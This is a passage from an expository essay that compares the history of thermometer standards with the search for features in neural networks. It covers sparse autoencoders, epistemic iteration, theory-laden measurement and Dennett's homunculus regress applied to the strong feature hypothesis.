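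We can reject water as a thermometer fluid without knowing any true temperature. It contracts as it warms from 0 to about 4 °C, so the reading on a water thermometer would fall at first when heated from 0 °C. Choosing between mercury and alcohol is harder. The notes list four attitudes to the choice, and each has a counterpart for neural network features.

| Attitude | Thermometers | Features |
|---|---|---|
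| Operationalism | Each type defines its own kind of temperature | Each SAE defines its own features |
| Simple conventionalism | Any type can be the standard | Any dictionary can be the standard |
| Sophisticated conventionalism | The standard should make the laws of heat simplest | The features should make the network's causal graph simplest |
| Realism | Temperature is objective, so only one type can be right | The network has one true set of features |

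Chang calls the realist's difficulty the problem of nomic measurement. It is procedural circularity with a law of expansion in place of a circuit. We need the law to measure temperature, but we can't establish the law without already knowing the temperature.

In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the temperature the mixture should reach. Mercury thermometers came closest to the calculated values. But the calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming, which nobody could check without a reliable thermometer.

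In the 1840s, Victor Regnault asked only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well even when they contained air at different densities. This gave scientists a reason to prefer air thermometers, though it didn't prove that air expands evenly. Comparing SAEs trained from different random seeds is the same kind of test. It can show that a method isn't fully reliable, but a method that gives the same answer every time may still be wrong.

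Agreement between different types of instrument was also hard to interpret. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. According to NYU notes on this episode, critics objected that other people found the clay hard to reproduce and that nobody had reason to think it shrank evenly. But the alternatives also rested on unproven assumptions. One inferred a hot object's temperature from how long it took to cool, which requires a law of cooling. Chang writes of the rival standards that "their main strength was in their agreement with each other".

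That agreement was evidence because an error in the law of cooling is unlikely to match an error in the expansion of air at every temperature. Agreement between SAEs and transcoders is weaker evidence, because both methods favour descriptions with few active features.

### Progress by repeated correction

According to Chang, scientists made progress without a secure starting point through a process called epistemic iteration. As The HPS Podcast summarises it, an inquiry begins from an imperfect position, and its results help to correct that position. People first judged roughly how hot things were by touch. They used these judgments to choose liquids that expanded when heated, and then trusted the thermometers made with them over their own hands. The same lukewarm water can feel warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, and a thermometer shows which impression to discount.

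A numerical example shows when such a process works. Suppose we correct an estimate x by repeatedly replacing it with 10 + x/5. Starting at 0 gives 10, 12, 12.4 and 12.48, while starting at 100 gives 30, 16, 13.2 and 12.64. Both sequences approach 12.5, so the first guess hardly matters after a few rounds. But if the rule returned x itself, every first guess would look correct, and repeating the rule would never change it.

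Searches for features can also go wrong because they can have several stopping points. In the example with two layers of coloured shapes, the search ended with either parts or whole objects, depending on which layer we updated first. Iteration can therefore improve a description without leading to the best one. Chang's claim allows for this. NYU's *Study Questions for Chang (2004) Inventing Temperature* report that Chang offers coherentism, the view that beliefs support each other without a foundation, as a philosophy of progress rather than justification. On this view, we can have grounds for thinking that our description is better than the last one without being able to show that it is right.

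Hu and colleagues propose a procedure with a similar structure for interpretability. Put as a series of steps, it is roughly as follows:

1. Choose something to explain the behaviour with, such as neurons, features, circuits or patterns across many neurons, and treat the choice as a hypothesis.
2. Find out whether the network uses the information it carries.
3. Find out what job it does, as well as whether it matters.
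4. Work out how the different jobs depend on each other.
5. See what stays the same under other conditions or in other networks, and use the result to reconsider the first step.

A study may cover only some of these steps or take them in a different order. At every step, researchers should also ask how much the result depends on their measurement method. For example, when they copy activations from one input to another, the result can depend on how they altered the input.

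Two experiments show why the third and fourth steps are separate from the second. When researchers temporarily silenced one brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing suffered immediately. When they destroyed the region, the birds recovered without it. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions too, so it gave a misleading idea of what the silenced region did. In mice preparing to move, activity in one region quickly returned to the expected pattern after researchers silenced it on one side of the brain. When they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover before the movement was due. Each side could apparently keep the plan and restore it in the other, which a study of either side alone would not have revealed.

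The fifth step makes the procedure iterative. If researchers start with individual SAE features and find that these change from run to run while the subspace containing them stays the same, they can begin again with the subspace as their unit. Chang's scientists did the same when they used an instrument to correct the sense of touch that had helped them choose it.

Hu and colleagues give no rule for deciding when to stop, or when a new unit is better than the old one. Their main guide is stability across conditions, but a mistaken unit can also be stable. In physics, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, eventually used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without reference to any particular liquid or gas. Scientists could then ask how far an air thermometer departed from that definition. No general theory of neural networks yet defines a feature independently of the methods for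 finding one.

In other ways, interpretability researchers are better off than the makers of thermometers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that these researchers can measure every activation exactly and repeat an experiment perfectly. But they are uncertain which combinations of activations to treat as units. The paper compares features to subatomic particles, which physicists posited to explain what they could see.

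### Assumptions built into the instrument

Philosophers call an observation theory-laden if it depends on theoretical assumptions. A reading of 50 on an evenly marked mercury thermometer depends on the assumption that mercury expands evenly. Using an SAE similarly depends on the assumption that activations are sums of a few directions, each with a single strength. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard this as one specific interpretation of features and don't commit to it.

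The assumption affects what researchers find. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle in two dimensions. An SAE might divide the circle into eight arcs and assign an entry to each. The entries could be accurately labeled "early morning," "late morning" and so on. A researcher who read only the labels might conclude that the network has eight separate features for parts of the day. To discover the circle, the researcher would have to look at how the eight entries' directions are arranged, which they may not think to do from the SAE's list of entries alone.

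Theory also influences which results count as problems. When a larger SAE splits one feature into several, many researchers treat this as a sign that the method hasn't found the right features. That follows only if the network has a single true decomposition, which Williams and colleagues doubt.

SAEs can still provide evidence, because their results can conflict with the assumptions built into them. Alcohol and mercury thermometers disagree, which shows, without a third thermometer, that the two liquids can't both expand evenly with temperature. Similarly, if an SAE needs more and more entries to reduce its error on some group of inputs, the network may be representing those inputs in a way that doesn't fit the SAE's format. Such a conflict shows only that some assumption is wrong, and researchers still have to work out which one.

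### A regress of inner interpreters

Repeated correction might eventually produce a feature that passes every test for a concept. Saying that the network understands the concept because it activates this feature would still leave open what understands the feature. If the answer is another feature, the same question arises again. Philosophers call the imagined reader inside the mind a homunculus, or "little man", who would need a smaller one inside him to explain his own understanding.

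The philosopher Daniel Dennett answered that not everything a system knows has to be written down inside it. Suppose we explain how someone finds a legal move in chess by saying that they consult a mental picture of the board. They then have to find a legal move on the mental board, which is much the same problem. We could add a mental rule about how knights move, but the person would still have to interpret and apply it. At some point, the explanation has to reach something that behaves correctly without consulting anything further. Dennett calls this tacit representation, in contrast to explicit representation, where some part of the system stands for the thing represented.

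A simple network can have tacit knowledge of the knight's move in chess. It has 64 input neurons, one for each square the knight might be on, and 64 output neurons, one for each square it might move to. There are 4,096 connections between them. We give a weight of 1 to the 336 that correspond to legal moves on an empty board and a weight of 0 to the rest. When we activate the input neuron for the knight's position, the output neurons for its legal moves become active, and no others do. A complete list of the neurons would contain 128 labels, such as "knight on b1" and "can move to c3", but none of the neurons represents the rule that a knight moves two squares in one direction and one to the side. The rule is in the weights, whose only function is to multiply the input neurons' activations.

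Smith used the regress and Dennett's answer to argue against what the essay calls the strong feature hypothesis. The hypothesis claims that everything a network represents has its own direction in activation space, and that each of these directions has a single meaning that people can understand. If both claims were true, a long enough list of features would describe the whole computation. In the knight network, the complete list of features still leaves out the rule. Smith later concluded that the regress was probably always fatal to versions of the hypothesis that include the second claim.

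A defender could reply that features only carry information for circuits to use, so no feature has to understand anything. This avoids the regress, because an explanation can end with arithmetic, but the defender must then give up the idea that a list of features is enough. Smith is also sceptical of a weaker hypothesis, that networks mostly compute with directions that may or may not mean anything to people, but considers it more defensible. The regress argument doesn't count against the many features that researchers have found. Smith accepts that networks represent many things explicitly, and only denies that they must represent everything that way.

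The argument is more powerful for human minds than for networks in one respect. We don't know every step by which a brain chooses a chess move, so someone might still imagine an inner reader. In a network, we can follow every step of the calculation and see that there isn't one. We still don't know how much of a large network's knowledge is explicit, and this is a question for experiments.

Smith gives the example of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, which combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. If AlphaZero selects a move after a long search, some variable must record the decision. But the reason for the decision may be spread over thousands of positions the search examined, with no single variable representing it.

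This affects some researchers' proposal to check whether a model is safe by listing all its features and looking for dangerous ones. Smith compares the problem to animals, whose many separate behaviours tend to spread their genes even though nothing in the animal has to represent that goal. A network could likewise pursue a goal through many separate circuits, and a search through its features might find none that represents the goal.
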